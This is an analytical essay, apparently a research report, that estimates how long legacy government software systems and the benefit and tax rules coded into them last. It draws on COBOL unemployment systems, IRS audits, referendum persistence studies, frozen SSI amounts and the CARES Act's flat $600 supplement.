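The US states are a better group to study, because nobody chose them for being out of date. Every state once ran its unemployment benefits on COBOL, and Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, found that 22 of the 50 had left it by 2020. The count excludes Washington, DC, but including it would move the half-life by less than two years either way.

Navarrete classified seven states by writing to officials and 26 from news articles, and ruled out COBOL in another 13 because a national support centre classed their systems as modernised. Navarrete classified one of the remaining four from a job advertisement that asked for COBOL skills. A national association of state workforce agencies has its own category of "antiquated" systems, and using it instead would reclassify only Alabama and Nebraska.

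With 28 of 50 remaining, the survival share is 0.56. The half-life then depends on when the clock starts.

| Start of the clock | Years to 2020 | Hazard rate per year | Half-life | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 45 | 1.3% | 54 years | 35 to 87 |
| 2000 | 20 | 2.9% | 24 years | 16 to 39 |

The start date affects the estimated half-life far more than the doubtful classifications do. If Alabama and Nebraska were both reclassified in the same direction, 26 or 30 states would remain, and the half-life from 2000 would be 21 or 27 years. Changing the start date more than doubles the half-life. The intervals are calculated as if each state decides alone, so they are somewhat too narrow if states influence one another.

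Both start dates, 1975 and 2000, are assumptions, because Navarrete's study gives no dates for when states adopted COBOL or left it. An estimate of how long a COBOL benefit system lasts should count from when each state's system went live. Wisconsin had been updating and extending its system for about 50 years by 2020, so 1975 isn't absurd as a rough average. An estimate of how fast states leave once leaving is practical should start later, and 2000 is a guess at when it became practical.

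Starting in 2000 also assumes that all 50 states were still on COBOL then. At the hazard rate in the 1975 row, about 14 states would already have left by 2000. If a search of state records found no exits by then, the 1975 row would be wrong, and if it found 14, the 2000 row would be. A new count today would help much less, because at the two rates about 26 or 23 states would still be on COBOL in 2026, which is too close to tell apart. Researchers would therefore learn more by dating the 22 known exits than by updating the total.

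Navarrete notes that states with less generous benefits, such as Florida and North Carolina, were more likely to have modernised, while California and New Jersey had not. The half that modernised was not a random sample, so an average exit rate may be a poor guide to any particular state.

### What an inventory adds

A full inventory of an agency's systems avoids the selection bias of a list of problem systems. The IRS keeps such an inventory, and its inspector general, TIGTA, has audited it repeatedly. The audits show that changes in record-keeping can easily be mistaken for changes in the systems themselves.

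TIGTA's *Legacy Systems Management Needs Improvement* (2020) reported 669 systems in the IRS inventory, but 288 lacked a recorded age, a recorded programming language or both. TIGTA classed 231 of the other 381, or 61 percent, as legacy. The true share of the whole inventory could have been anywhere from 35 percent, if all the undocumented systems were modern, to 78 percent, if all were legacy. In TIGTA's *IRS Does Not Have Specific Plans to Replace and Decommission Legacy Systems* (2024), the records were complete, and 346 of 733 systems, or 47 percent, were legacy.

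Someone who compared the two counts would conclude that legacy systems had multiplied by half in four years. Someone who compared the two percentages would conclude that the IRS was getting rid of them. Most of the difference probably comes from filling in the missing records. Even with perfect records, the change in a count mixes several things:

```
legacy now = legacy before
           + systems that have become old enough to count
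           + systems newly identified as legacy
           - systems retired
```

The second line alone can be large. In 2020, TIGTA found 49 systems that would become legacy within ten years if nobody acted. Only the last line provides information about how long systems last, and it can't be calculated from the totals.

The complete inventory does allow a rough estimate of another sort. Suppose that all 47 percent counted as legacy because they were at least 25 years old, and none only because of an obsolete language, that the agency had always built systems at the same pace, and that the hazard rate was constant. Then 47 percent of systems survive to 25, and the half-life is about 23 years:

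```
25 * 0.693 / -ln(0.47) = 23
```

Some of those systems are surely less than 25 years old and were counted only because of their programming language, which biases the estimate upward. The inventory has also been growing, which lowers the systems' average age and biases the estimate downward. I wouldn't put much weight on the estimate, but it is the only one of these that covers an agency's ordinary systems as well as its notorious ones.

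There is little direct evidence of retirements at the IRS. As of December 2023, the agency had identified 107 of its legacy systems as candidates for retirement, and TIGTA found specific plans for two of them. The IRS had set up an office in August 2021 to reduce its number of systems, but the office closed in January 2023. A larger effort was meant to move the work of dozens of case management systems, which staff use to track taxpayers' cases, onto one platform. The IRS had spent $190 million on the platform by January 2024. As of April 2025, it had retired none of the 54 systems involved, according to TIGTA's *Although Enterprise Case Management Modernization Has Begun* (2025). The IRS replied that it had retired several components.

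The hazard rate can be above zero even when no endings have been observed. In that case, its upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the total years of observation. (At that rate, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no endings.) From the platform's first release in December 2020 to April 2025, 54 systems had a combined total of about 230 years of observation, so the limit is 1.3 percent a year and the half-life is at least 53 years.

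That interval is far too narrow because it treats the 54 systems as 54 separate tests. They all depended on one program, whose leaders had decided in 2023 to put new functions for users ahead of shutting old systems down. A different decision might have ended a dozen of them at once, so the evidence is closer to one observation than to 54. The same problem affects any agency where a single budget or manager controls many systems.

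Later IRS counts may not be comparable with these, because the agency changed its definition of "legacy" in April 2025. The definition no longer considers age or technology, and now covers systems that hinder the agency's most important work. The IRS told TIGTA that many of its compliance applications no longer qualified as legacy, so the official count can fall even if the agency switches off no systems.

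Britain's figures have the same weaknesses. The *State of digital government review* estimated that legacy technology made up 28 percent of central government systems in 2024, up from 26 percent in 2023, but it acknowledged that organisations don't measure this consistently. The share ranged from 10 percent to between 60 and 70 percent among police forces and hospital trusts. The share can also rise while the number of legacy systems stays the same. If a department has 100 systems, 26 of them legacy, and shuts down seven modern ones, its legacy share rises to 28 percent.

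Britain has also changed its definition. The government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, from August 2026, defines legacy systems by burden and risk and deliberately leaves out age. That is sensible for deciding what to fix, but it makes the next inventory less useful for estimating lifetimes. The remaining evidence is striking single cases, such as the Police National Computer, Britain's main database of criminal records, which dates from 1974 and was still in use 49 years later, according to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023). Like the oldest IRS application, it shows that a system can last that long, but not how often this happens.

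### From systems to rules

The central estimates from the 2019 group, the states and the IRS inventory range from 11 to 54 years, but they are for systems, not rules. A system's half-life doesn't set an upper or lower limit on how long its rules last. A rule can end while its system keeps running, and a count of states using COBOL would not include Alabama's changes to its benefit cap and formula. A rule can also outlive its system if a migration preserves the system's behaviour.

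A simple model shows how much the system's lifetime matters:

```
rule's hazard rate = rate at which lawmakers or officials end the rule
                   + (system's hazard rate * share of rules lost in a replacement)
```

If the system's hazard rate is 3 percent a year, close to the estimate for the states from 2000, and lawmakers and officials end 2 percent of rules a year, a rule's half-life depends on how many rules are lost when the system is replaced. If a replacement loses one rule in twenty, a rule's hazard rate is 2.15 percent a year and its half-life is 32 years. If the agency redesigns everything and loses half the rules, the rate is 3.5 percent and the half-life is 20 years.

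In the first case, doubling the system's hazard rate would shorten the rule's half-life by only about two years, so even a perfect estimate of how long systems last would be of little help in estimating how long rules last. The rate at which people change rules matters much more, and no audit or inventory of systems records it.

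## Separating the software's effect from the law's own staying power

Laws could last for generations before computers carried them out. To estimate how much the software adds to a rule's lifetime, one needs to know how long the rule would have lasted without it.

### How long a close vote matters

The best baseline is Zach Freitas-Groff's *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (zdgroff, 2023), which covers more than 800 US state policies put to close referendums since 1900.

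Freitas-Groff introduced the question with the example of Oregon, which has an income tax, and Washington, which does not, apparently because of choices made nearly a century ago. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Two State Tax Systems Have (and Haven’t) Shaped Metro Portland* (2012), Oregon adopted its tax in 1930. Washington's voters approved one by a wide margin in 1932, but the state's supreme court struck it down five to four. The difference may now be ending. In March 2026, The Donut's *Red and blue states are growing further apart on income tax* (2026) listed Washington among the states moving to tax high earners more, with a bill awaiting the governor's signature.

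One pair of states can't show how common this is, and counting old laws can't show what passing them achieved, because a popular policy might have become law eventually even if it had lost a particular vote. Freitas-Groff therefore used a *regression discontinuity design*, which applies when something takes effect once a measured quantity crosses a known threshold, as a policy does when it gets more than 50 percent of the vote. Policies that got 49.5 percent and 50.5 percent should be similar in popularity, cost and subject, but only the second group became law. If the share in force decades later jumps at the threshold, passage is the likely cause. He used votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold and traced whether each policy, or a version of it, was in force in later years.

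Passing a policy raised the chance that it was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had barely failed. Many of the policies that failed were passed within the first few decades, and after that the gap stopped closing.

The 100-year figures can only come from votes held by about 1923, decades before any government owned a computer. Those policies therefore lasted a long time without software, and many probably never needed any.

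The study also gives a rough value for something that inventories of systems leave out, the rate at which people end rules. If 80 percent of enacted policies are in force after 100 years, and none were repealed and later restored, they end at about 0.2 percent a year:

```
-ln(0.80) / 100 = 0.0022
```

That is about a tenth of the 2 percent hazard rate assumed for a rule in the earlier model. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Freitas-Groff counts an amended version as the same policy. By that standard, Alabama's unemployment benefit would have survived every change to its cap and divisor.

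### Why narrow wins last

Freitas-Groff argues that ballot results persist because people stop paying attention. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then falls back towards its normal level, and few people bother to repeal what passed or revive what failed. This explanation rests on a game-theoretic model in which political interest varies over time (Stanford IRiSS, *Zach Freitas-Groff*).

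He checked several other explanations. Neither his own ratings of the policies' impact nor official projections of their cost predicted persistence, so policies do not seem to last because they are trivial. Excluding obsolete policies made the effect larger, so they do not explain it either. He found no sign that voters change their minds after a policy passes, or that policies build their own support. Policies that had more news coverage before the campaign, or that directly affected more people, persisted less, as the attention account predicts.

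If he is right, obscure rules should last longest whether or not they are written into software. This makes the software's effect harder to isolate, since a rule about which months of wages count towards a benefit is obscure both as law and as code. Someone who finds it unchanged after 30 years in a COBOL program could easily attribute its survival to the program, even if the rule would have lasted as long without it.

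The study is a weaker guide to embedded rules than to policy in general. Tax policies persisted less than policies on other subjects, and bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. Freitas-Groff suspects that people compromise more easily on policies they can adjust by degrees. Benefit and tax software contains many such policies, so 0.2 percent a year is probably too low for most of its rules, and certainly too low for amounts.

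Results from close votes also may not apply to other votes. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) found that narrowly approved school spending raised local house prices, but warned that the effect might differ where the vote was not close. In Freitas-Groff's simulation, the effect after 100 years was about a quarter lower for policies with more than 55 percent support. His samples of ordinary legislation and foreign referendums show a similar pattern, but they are much smaller and cover fewer years.

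Supporters of a failed policy can also try again, which narrows the gap between policies that passed and policies that failed. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) describes how, in local spending votes, a simple comparison of narrow wins and losses also picks up the results of later votes. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found no systematic pattern in how towns revised land preservation proposals that had failed the first time. Adjusting for repeat attempts, Freitas-Groff put the effect of a successful campaign at around 60 points instead of 40. The adjustment assumes that a win on the fifth attempt has the same effect as a win on the first.

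### Frozen and indexed amounts

Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is a US federal payment for people with little money who are over 65, blind or disabled. A single person with more than $2,000 in savings and other countable assets generally can't get it. *This Is the U.S. Government’s Most Maddening Poverty Trap* (Blondin, 2026) reports that the limit was still disqualifying people in October 2026.

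The history of the $2,000 limit suggests that the law, rather than an old computer system, has kept it in place. The limit rose by $100 every January, from $1,600 in 1985 to $2,000 in 1989, on a schedule fixed in advance, and then the schedule ended. This explains why Vallas, a fellow at the National Academy of Social Insurance, dates the last adjustment by Congress to 1984, while DisabilitySecrets' *Important Changes for Social Security and SSI Disability in 2026* says that the limit last rose in 1989. The agency made all five increases with the computers of the 1980s, so computers probably don't explain why the limit hasn't risen since.

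The rest of the SSI formula shows the same thing. Take a person whose only income is $200 a month from Social Security, an example that the Social Security Administration worked through in 2001 and repeated in its *Annual Statistical Supplement, 2022* (2022). The agency ignores the first $20 and subtracts the rest from the maximum payment. The last line applies the same formula to 2026:

```
2001:  531 - (200 - 20) = 351
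2022:  841 - (200 - 20) = 661
2026:  994 - (200 - 20) = 814
```

The maximum payment nearly doubled in 25 years, while the $20 stayed the same. The asset limit was worth almost four months of the maximum payment in 2001 and about two months in 2026.

The Social Security Administration's *2026 Cost-of-Living Adjustment (COLA) Fact Sheet* sets moving and frozen amounts side by side. (All the amounts below are for a single person.)

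| Amount | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum SSI payment per month | $967 | $994 |
| Monthly earnings that SSI ignores for students | $2,350 | $2,410 |
| Yearly earnings subject to Social Security tax | $176,100 | $184,500 |
| SSI asset limit | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Yearly earnings above which an extra Medicare tax applies | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The Medicare threshold took effect in January 2013, long after the COBOL systems were built, and it has not changed in the 13 years since. This shows that an amount can stay fixed without old software.

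Payments rise because the Social Security Act ties them to a price index. On October 14, 2026, the Social Security Administration announced a 3.6 percent increase for 76 million people (*Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027*, 2026). The first higher SSI payments were due eleven weeks later, on December 31, even though the agency's retirement benefits still depend on COBOL. The maximum SSI payment for one person rises to $1,029 (Paluzzi, *Social Security COLA 2027*, 2026).

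Official tables can change too, when officials rewrite them. The Social Security Administration judges many disability claims against lists of medical criteria, and a comprehensive revision of the list for heart and circulatory disorders took effect on October 30, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Cardiovascular Disorder Listings Effective October 30, 2026* (2026).

Critics of the asset limit blame lawmakers and officials. In a law article whose abstract appears in Rosser (2026, *New Article*), Jaclyne Berger faults Congress and the agency for failing to update the limit for almost forty years. Vallas reports efforts in both parties to reform it, and Newsroom America reports that the agency has published a cost estimate for the SSI Savings Penalty Elimination Act. If Congress raised the limit and the agency then needed two years to reprogram its systems, the software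 would account for about 5 percent of a 40-year lifetime.

The SSI amounts show that rules handled by the same agency can last for very different lengths of time because the law treats them differently. This doesn't rule out an effect from old software, since a yearly change of amount is the easiest kind to make.

### A fair comparison

To isolate the software's effect, a study would compare how long places with old systems and places with new ones take to apply the same legal change correctly after it is enacted.

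Researchers should study rule changes imposed from outside, such as those Congress applies to every state at once. A state that writes its own rules may avoid those its computers can't handle, which would make old systems look faster than they are. Researchers should classify each system as it stood on the day the change was enacted, and should consider more than its programming language. A COBOL program that stores the benefit cap in a table may be faster to update than a Java program with the cap hardcoded.

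The study also needs to define when a state has finished implementing a new rule. A workable definition might be the first week in which 99 percent of a random sample of payments match a calculation done by hand. States that haven't reached 99 percent when the study ends should stay in the data as censored cases. The law's effective date wouldn't work as the measure because the legislature picks it, and the first payment under a new rule may be wrong. Written instructions aren't enough either. Social Security updated its staff manual three days after the new heart criteria took effect, but this doesn't show when staff began applying them correctly.

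Even then, states with old systems may be slow for other reasons, such as having too few staff. A second, simpler change helps to check this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress orders both a flat supplement and one capped at each worker's past earnings:

| Weeks from enactment to correct payment | Old systems | New systems |
|---|---|---|
| Flat supplement | 6 | 2 |
| Individually capped supplement | 30 | 10 |

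States with old systems take 20 weeks longer over the capped supplement, but the four numbers don't show how much of that gap is due to the software. If general slowness adds the same number of weeks to any task, it accounts for 4 weeks, the gap on the flat supplement, and the software adds the other 16. If general slowness multiplies the time instead, these states take three times as long over everything, and the old software adds no further delay on the capped supplement, even though its rule is more complicated.

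The flat supplement is also an imperfect comparison because it too has to go through the software. Adding a change that needs no programming, such as a new rule about which documents caseworkers accept, would improve the test. If states with old systems were also three times slower to make that change, the software would probably not be the main cause of the delay.

A larger difficulty is that the comparison measures time from enactment, but the software may have most of its effect before then. Policies that officials drop on the advice of IT staff, as in Massachusetts, would never enter the comparison. A delay of months adds little to the life of a rule that lasts for decades, but the rule can stay in place indefinitely if the legislature never tries to change it.

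Measuring deterrence requires counting how often lawmakers propose and pass formula changes before and after an agency replaces its system. A rise afterwards would suggest that the old system had deterred them, but it could also mean that the state bought a new system because it was already planning reforms. Researchers could adapt Freitas-Groff's method to tell these explanations apart. If a government scored agencies' bids for replacement money and funded every bid above a cutoff, researchers could compare how much the rules changed over the next twenty years at agencies just above and just below it.

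### The nearest existing evidence

Britain in 2022 comes close to the design, because one government was considering the same kind of increase for benefits on old and new systems. But the two months quoted for the older working-age benefits was an advance estimate, and it covers only a change of rates, which is the kind of change old systems should handle best.

The individually capped supplement that the US Congress considered in March 2020 would have been harder to implement. No state had to build it, so we don't know how long it would have taken, and the states' forecast of six to eight months did not separate those with old systems from the rest. The episode is better evidence that expected delays deter lawmakers from choosing a rule, since Congress settled for a flat $600 after hearing the forecast.

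Navarrete compares states that used COBOL in 2020 with states that did not. The comparison meets the design's requirement for a shared federal change, but the states had chosen whether to modernise, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

None of this evidence includes the date on which each state first paid the right amounts. Agencies probably have much of that information in their release logs, error reports and records of back payments. Collecting it for the flat $600 supplement would fill in one row of the table above with real numbers. To fill in the row for a complicated rule, researchers would need a federal change that states had to program, and they would have to record what each state was running before the change.

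## Identifying what holds an embedded rule in place

Comparing old and new systems can show that software delays a legal change, but not why. The reason matters because it affects what could end the rule. A rule persists through *inertia* when changing it is costly or nobody tries, and through *enforcement* when some person or group acts to prevent change. Cheaper programming would weaken inertia but might do nothing about enforcement. The longest forecasts of value lock-in assume enforcement, so a rule that somebody defends is better evidence for them than a rule that an agency hasn't got round to changing.

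### Undocumented rules and the people who remember them

An agency can't safely change a rule it can't find. Programmers often edit code without updating the specification, and after enough edits the program is the only complete record of what the agency does. For example, France's odd rounding rule existed only in the compiler.

The Jackpot's *What It Really Takes to Migrate COBOL, and Why DOGE Will Fail*, a repost of an article by the group We the Builders, reports that very little about the US Social Security Administration's COBOL systems is written down and that "people are essentially the documentation". Often only someone who has worked there for 50 years can confirm how something should work. The group was arguing against a quick migration by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty.

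When such an employee retires, the agency can still run test cases through the program to learn what it does. The tests won't show whether an odd result is a legal requirement or a mistake from 1987, so a cautious programmer will leave it alone.

Agencies are also short of people who know the old languages. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), a review of outdated federal systems, notes that the supply of people with COBOL and assembly skills is dwindling. In spring 2020 several states needed COBOL programmers at once. Some came out of retirement to help, but Navarrete reports that there were still too few. An agency can fix this shortage by training people, but knowledge of a particular system is harder to replace, especially if it belongs to a contractor whose staff move on. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) found that most of the eight states it looked at lacked the staff and expertise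 to modernise, and that all eight relied heavily on contractors.

### Connected systems and the cost of testing

Other programs often depend on a rule's output. According to The Connector's *Born Under Punchcards*, staff at California's unemployment agency wrote macros (short scripts that automate routine steps) on top of a COBOL database from the 1980s to avoid writing more COBOL. The macros work only while the database behaves as it does now, so anyone who changes the database has to fix them too. This gives the agency another reason to keep the old system.

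Even after the programmers have changed everything, they have to test it. The Social Security article puts testing, rather than moving the code, as the longest part of a migration. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a new program pays 500,000 people a week and gets one case in a thousand wrong. That is 500 people with the wrong payment, but a test on 1,000 random cases has a 37 percent chance of missing the fault entirely:

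```
chance of missing it with 1,000 cases:  0.999^1000 = 0.37
cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing it:  about 3,000
```

Each test case also needs a correct answer. Working out 3,000 answers by hand from the law is slow, and the old program can supply them overnight, so agencies tend to test a new system against the old one, as the IRS did. Testing already makes change expensive, and testing against the old system also makes copying its rules the easiest way to pass.

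The fear of a bad launch is reasonable. In *From Disrepair to Transformation*, Dixon (2020) told Congress that Washington, Maine and Minnesota had modernised their unemployment systems comparatively well, yet confusion, denials and phone calls rose in all three immediately after the launch. Dixon ran the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' access to benefits.

### Budgets that go mostly to upkeep

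The US federal government spends over $100 billion a year on IT, and GAO reports that about 80 percent of it typically goes on operating and maintaining existing systems. People often cite this figure as proof that old systems use up the money for replacing them. The figure covers all existing systems, though, including new ones, and a well-run agency could have the same split:

```
upkeep share = u * L / (1 + u * L)

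u = yearly upkeep as a share of the cost of building the system
L = years in use
```

If upkeep costs 20 percent of the building cost each year and the agency replaces every system after 20 years, *u* times *L* is 4 and the upkeep share is 80 percent. If the agency replaces them after 40 years, the share is 89 percent. The federal figure shows that little money is left for new systems, but not whether old systems are the reason.

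State unemployment agencies are a clearer case of a budget keeping old systems running. The federal government pays most of their administrative costs through grants that depend on the number of claims. According to Dixon, this funding fell from $2.21 billion in 2001 (roughly $3.2 billion in 2020 prices) to $2.14 billion in 2020, a real cut of about a third. None of it was set aside for IT. Congress tends to add money during recessions, when staff are too busy to replace anything, and the grants shrink again in quiet years, when staff would have time.

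Replacing a system also takes longer than a recession usually lasts. Six of the states in GAO's 2023 review expected to spend $35 million to $85 million each over two to seven years, according to Nextgov's *States need federal standards for tech used in unemployment programs, GAO says* (2023). Promised funding can also be withdrawn. After the pandemic, the federal government offered states up to $600 million for unemployment IT, but Congress cut that to $200 million in 2023.

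### Rules layered over decades

Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the non-profit Code for America and a deputy chief technology officer under President Obama, co-chaired a task force on California's backlog of unemployment claims in 2020. In an interview by Hendrix (2023), in *Recoding America*, she described finding layers of technology that had accumulated over time, with matching layers of policy and process. One claims processor, who had been there for 17 years, kept saying he had to check his answers because he was "the new guy". The people who really knew the rules had been there for 25 years or more.

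The state hired 5,000 people to clear the backlog. The task force showed that each new hire slowed the agency down, because the new hires couldn't process difficult claims and took up the time of the staff who could. CalMatters (2023) reports that Pahlka traces the dysfunction more to the policy environment than to the agency's "grab bag of somewhat connected, somewhat separate systems".

The policy layer can be large. When New Jersey legislators berated the state's labour commissioner over delayed payments, he brought in boxes holding 7,119 pages of active unemployment regulations and told them no agency could scale up under so many rules (Fortune, 2025).

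Layering holds rules in place because each new rule has to fit with those already there. Ten rules form 45 pairs that might conflict, and 20 form 190. Most pairs never interact, but somebody has to know which ones do. Adding an exception is usually safer than rewriting the original rule, but it leaves the next person with more to check. Pahlka argues in ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka* that American agencies under Eisenhower kept streamlining their procedures, a practice called "work simplification", and that the government later lost this remedy.

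This account comes from one reformer's experience and may not describe every agency. It also complicates the case for blaming software, because the 7,119 pages would be just as hard to rewrite if clerks applied them by hand. Some of the difficulty of reprogramming a benefit therefore comes from the law itself.

Pahlka also describes legislators who agree on a program's rules without agreeing on its purpose. One might want a health program to keep people out of emergency rooms and another might want it to hold down costs, but both can vote for the same detailed procedure. Changing the procedure later would reopen the disagreement, so it stays even if it serves neither purpose well.

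### The flat $600 in the CARES Act

In March 2020, while Congress was writing the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law, some negotiators wanted to pay unemployed workers a larger share of their former wages. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, later told the Senate that he had proposed this and been told that the states could not administer it, according to the Congressional Record (2020) for July 23. Wendell Primus, an adviser to the Democratic House speaker, told Navarrete much the same. In *Sen. Wyden Responds to GOP Opposition to Supercharging Unemployment Insurance*, Wyden quotes the Republican Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, as saying that most state systems used technology at least 30 years old and that a flat sum was the only way to pay people quickly. Democrats had reasons to like a generous flat payment, but Mnuchin had less obvious reason to invent the obstacle.

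Congress chose $600 a week because adding it to the average state benefit, which was $378 in late 2019, gave $978, roughly the average worker's wages. A flat sum based on the average worker's wages overpays anyone who earned much less. The table applies three policies to the earlier made-up example of a state benefit, which pays half of past wages up to $400.

| Past weekly wage | State benefit alone | With a flat $600 | With $600, capped at past wage | Topped up to 70 percent of past wage |
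|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $200 | $800 | $400 | $280 |
| $700 | $350 | $950 | $700 | $490 |
| $1,200 | $400 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $840 |

Under the flat $600, everyone in this invented state who had earned less than $1,000 a week would collect more than they used to earn.

Senator Ben Sasse proposed the cap in the fourth column. His amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2020) for March 25, is more complicated than the single line of code given earlier for the same idea, because it capped payments separately in three programs. One of them covered self-employed people, who had no wage record with the state, and the amendment left the Labor Secretary to decide which period's wages to count. States expected this cap to take six to eight months to set up. The amendment failed on a 48 to 48 vote, short of the 60 it needed, and the Senate then passed the whole bill 96 to 0.

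An earlier workaround made the flat payment more attractive. Reuters quoted Andrew Stettner of the Century Foundation, a think tank, who expected that states had kept their code from the flat $25 supplement of 2009 and could reuse it. If so, a choice made in one recession made the same kind of choice easier in the next, which is an example of path dependence.

In *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic*, Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020) combined earnings data with each state's benefit formula to estimate how many people gained. Their revised estimate was that 76 percent of eligible workers could receive more than their lost wages, higher than the 68 percent that the Senate committee cited in June. The median eligible worker could receive 145 percent of lost wages. When they also counted taxes and employer benefits such as health insurance, the figures fell to 69 and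 134 percent.

The same problem came up again that summer. Days before the $600 was due to expire, the White House proposed replacing it with about 70 percent of lost wages. The association of state workforce agencies told Congress that most states would need 8 to 20 weeks to make the change, according to GBH's *State unemployment agencies could take months to adapt to WH proposal* (2020). The Labor Department had already advised that states would find individual amounts "exceedingly difficult, if not impossible". It cited the technology and a problem that new software would not have solved: the difficulty of getting enough information about each person's wages.

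A Senate bill then tried to work around the delay by paying a flat $200 through September and 70 percent of wages from October (*Summary of UI Provisions in the HEALS Act*, 2020). This would have given states about nine weeks, near the low end of their own range. The bill did not become law, and the supplement that followed was a flat $300, paid until summer 2021.

By then, far more than eight months had passed since the CARES Act, so reprogramming time alone can't explain why the payment was still flat. States had no reason to program a rule that Congress had not passed, and Congress considered the rule only when it needed to pay people within weeks, so the reprogramming never began. The two forecasts of how long it would take also differed, from six to eight months in spring to two to five months in summer. This suggests that neither was precise, though the two policies were not identical.

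### What the old systems cost in 2020

Navarrete's study gives the best estimate of what leaving old systems in place can cost. It uses *difference-in-differences* to compare how spending changed in the 28 COBOL states and in the other 22 after the national emergency declaration of March 13, 2020. This method removes any fixed difference between states and any shock that hit all of them equally. The study measures each state's daily credit and debit card spending relative to January 2020.

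Over the rest of the year, card spending fell by an average of 2.8 percentage points more in the COBOL states. The gap peaked at 4.4 points eleven weeks after the declaration and was still 2.4 points at the end of December. The share of first payments that arrived more than 70 days late rose by 2.1 points more in those states. An average of 18.7 percent of payments were that late between June and December.

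To turn the spending gap into a loss of GDP, Navarrete counted only the four months of the $600 supplement and only the kinds of spending that people put on cards. The loss comes to at least $40 billion in 2019 prices. Working backwards, the calculation implies about $4.3 trillion a year of such spending in the 28 states:

```
0.028 * (121 / 365) * $4.3 trillion = $40 billion
```

The calculation treats each dollar of missing spending as a dollar of lost GDP, although some of it would have gone on imports.

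Some of the gap may have nothing to do with software. The COBOL states leaned Democratic, and their residents stayed at home more, which would have cut spending anyway. Navarrete controlled for each state's Republican vote share in 2016 as a stand-in for caution about the virus, which reduced the gap from 4.1 points to 2.8. Adding infection and death rates left it at 2.8, and adding five other characteristics, including poverty and the generosity of benefits, brought it to 2.6. Other pandemic aid per person was about the same in both groups of states. There was no significant gap among the richest quarter of consumers, who were least likely to claim unemployment benefits.

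These checks make a real effect likely, but its size is less certain. Adjusting for one rough measure of caution removed about a third of the original gap, and a better measure might remove more. Spending on in-person services such as restaurants fell further in COBOL states, but spending on remote services did not, a pattern caution would also produce. Navarrete acknowledges that some of the gap may come from other outdated features of these states' systems, such as websites that didn't work on phones.

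Other evidence on payment speed is mostly consistent with this. The Labor Department's inspector general found a "clear correlation" between modernised systems and faster first payments under the new programs, according to Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021). But Evermore, speaking for the department in *House Select Committee on Economic Disparity Issues Statement*, cautioned that upgraded technology alone did not necessarily predict how well a state coped. The measure of late payments also leaves out people who were never paid. Dixon reports that denials rose in modernised states while they fell elsewhere, and a state that rejects difficult claims will have fewer late payments.

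In normal times, the COBOL states were no slower to make first payments. In every month from January 2019 to February 2020, fewer than 2.5 percent of first payments in either group were more than 70 days late, and the COBOL states had the smaller share. This helps explain why the old systems lasted. In an ordinary year, replacing one would have cost a state tens of millions of dollars and risked a bad launch, all to fix a problem that did not appear in its performance figures.

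Navarrete estimates that modernising all 28 states' systems would have cost less than $500 million, based on a Wisconsin contract worth up to $16.5 million. Other states expected to pay $35 million to $85 million each, which would put the total at $1 billion to $2.4 billion. Either total is small compared with $40 billion, but each state's agency would have had to pay from its own budget, while shops and workers across the state would have benefited.

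### Whether anyone defends the rule

The mechanisms described so far can keep a rule in place even if every official would like it gone, because the rule can still be undocumented, entangled with other programs and expensive to test. Pahlka argues that many burdensome systems were never designed at all. California's application for food assistance once had 212 questions because many people could add a question but nobody had the authority to produce a sensible form.

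Rules that began by accident can acquire defenders. Pahlka told ChinaTalk that some people's business models depend on the dysfunction and that "there are constituencies for every dumb thing". A vendor paid to maintain a complicated system has a reason to oppose a simpler one. A rule that first persisted through inertia can therefore come to be enforced by people who benefit from it, and how it began is then a poor guide to what holds it in place.

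In Florida, enforcement may have held the rules in place from the start. The state had moved off COBOL, but Dixon testified that it built its new unemployment system on policies meant to limit access. In the year after the launch, more than twice as many workers were disqualified for being unavailable for work or not looking for it, while weekly claims fell by 20 percent. Florida had developed the system jointly with Massachusetts and New Mexico. When those states had similar problems, they went back to the vendor and fixed them. Florida failed two audits but addressed few of the faults.

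The three states shared a system, so the software alone can't explain why Florida did worse. Dixon's organisation had filed a complaint against Florida, and a failure to fix faults could result from neglect rather than intent. Even so, the best evidence here that somebody defended a rule comes from a modern system.

The CARES Act is a mixed case. Nobody needed to defend the states' benefit formulas, because the expected delay was enough to deter Congress from using a different calculation. The 48 senators who voted against the cap did block a change, but they were protecting a new, more generous payment. The vote doesn't show how many were worried about the computers and how many preferred to pay people more.

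### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several mechanisms usually keep the same rule in place, so the practical question is which of them would keep it there without the others. Each mechanism leaves different evidence.

| What holds the rule | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| No record outside the code | Staff have to read or run the program to say what the rule is |
| Loss of expertise | Work waits for one or two particular people |
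| Connected systems | Most of the planned edits are in other programs |
| Cost of testing | Testing takes up most of the estimated time |
| Budget | An approved change waits for money and starts when it arrives |
| Layers of rules | The new rule is hard to draft even on paper |
| Lawmakers adapting to the software | A proposal changes or disappears after the agency gives its estimate |
| A defender | Somebody spends money, votes or time on blocking the change |

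Researchers should first establish whether anyone has tried to change the rule. If nobody has, the agency's records will contain no delays, refusals or estimates, and the rule may just have escaped attention. Researchers should also ask staff about informal requests, because a minister who is told in a meeting that a change would take eight months may never put the proposal in writing.

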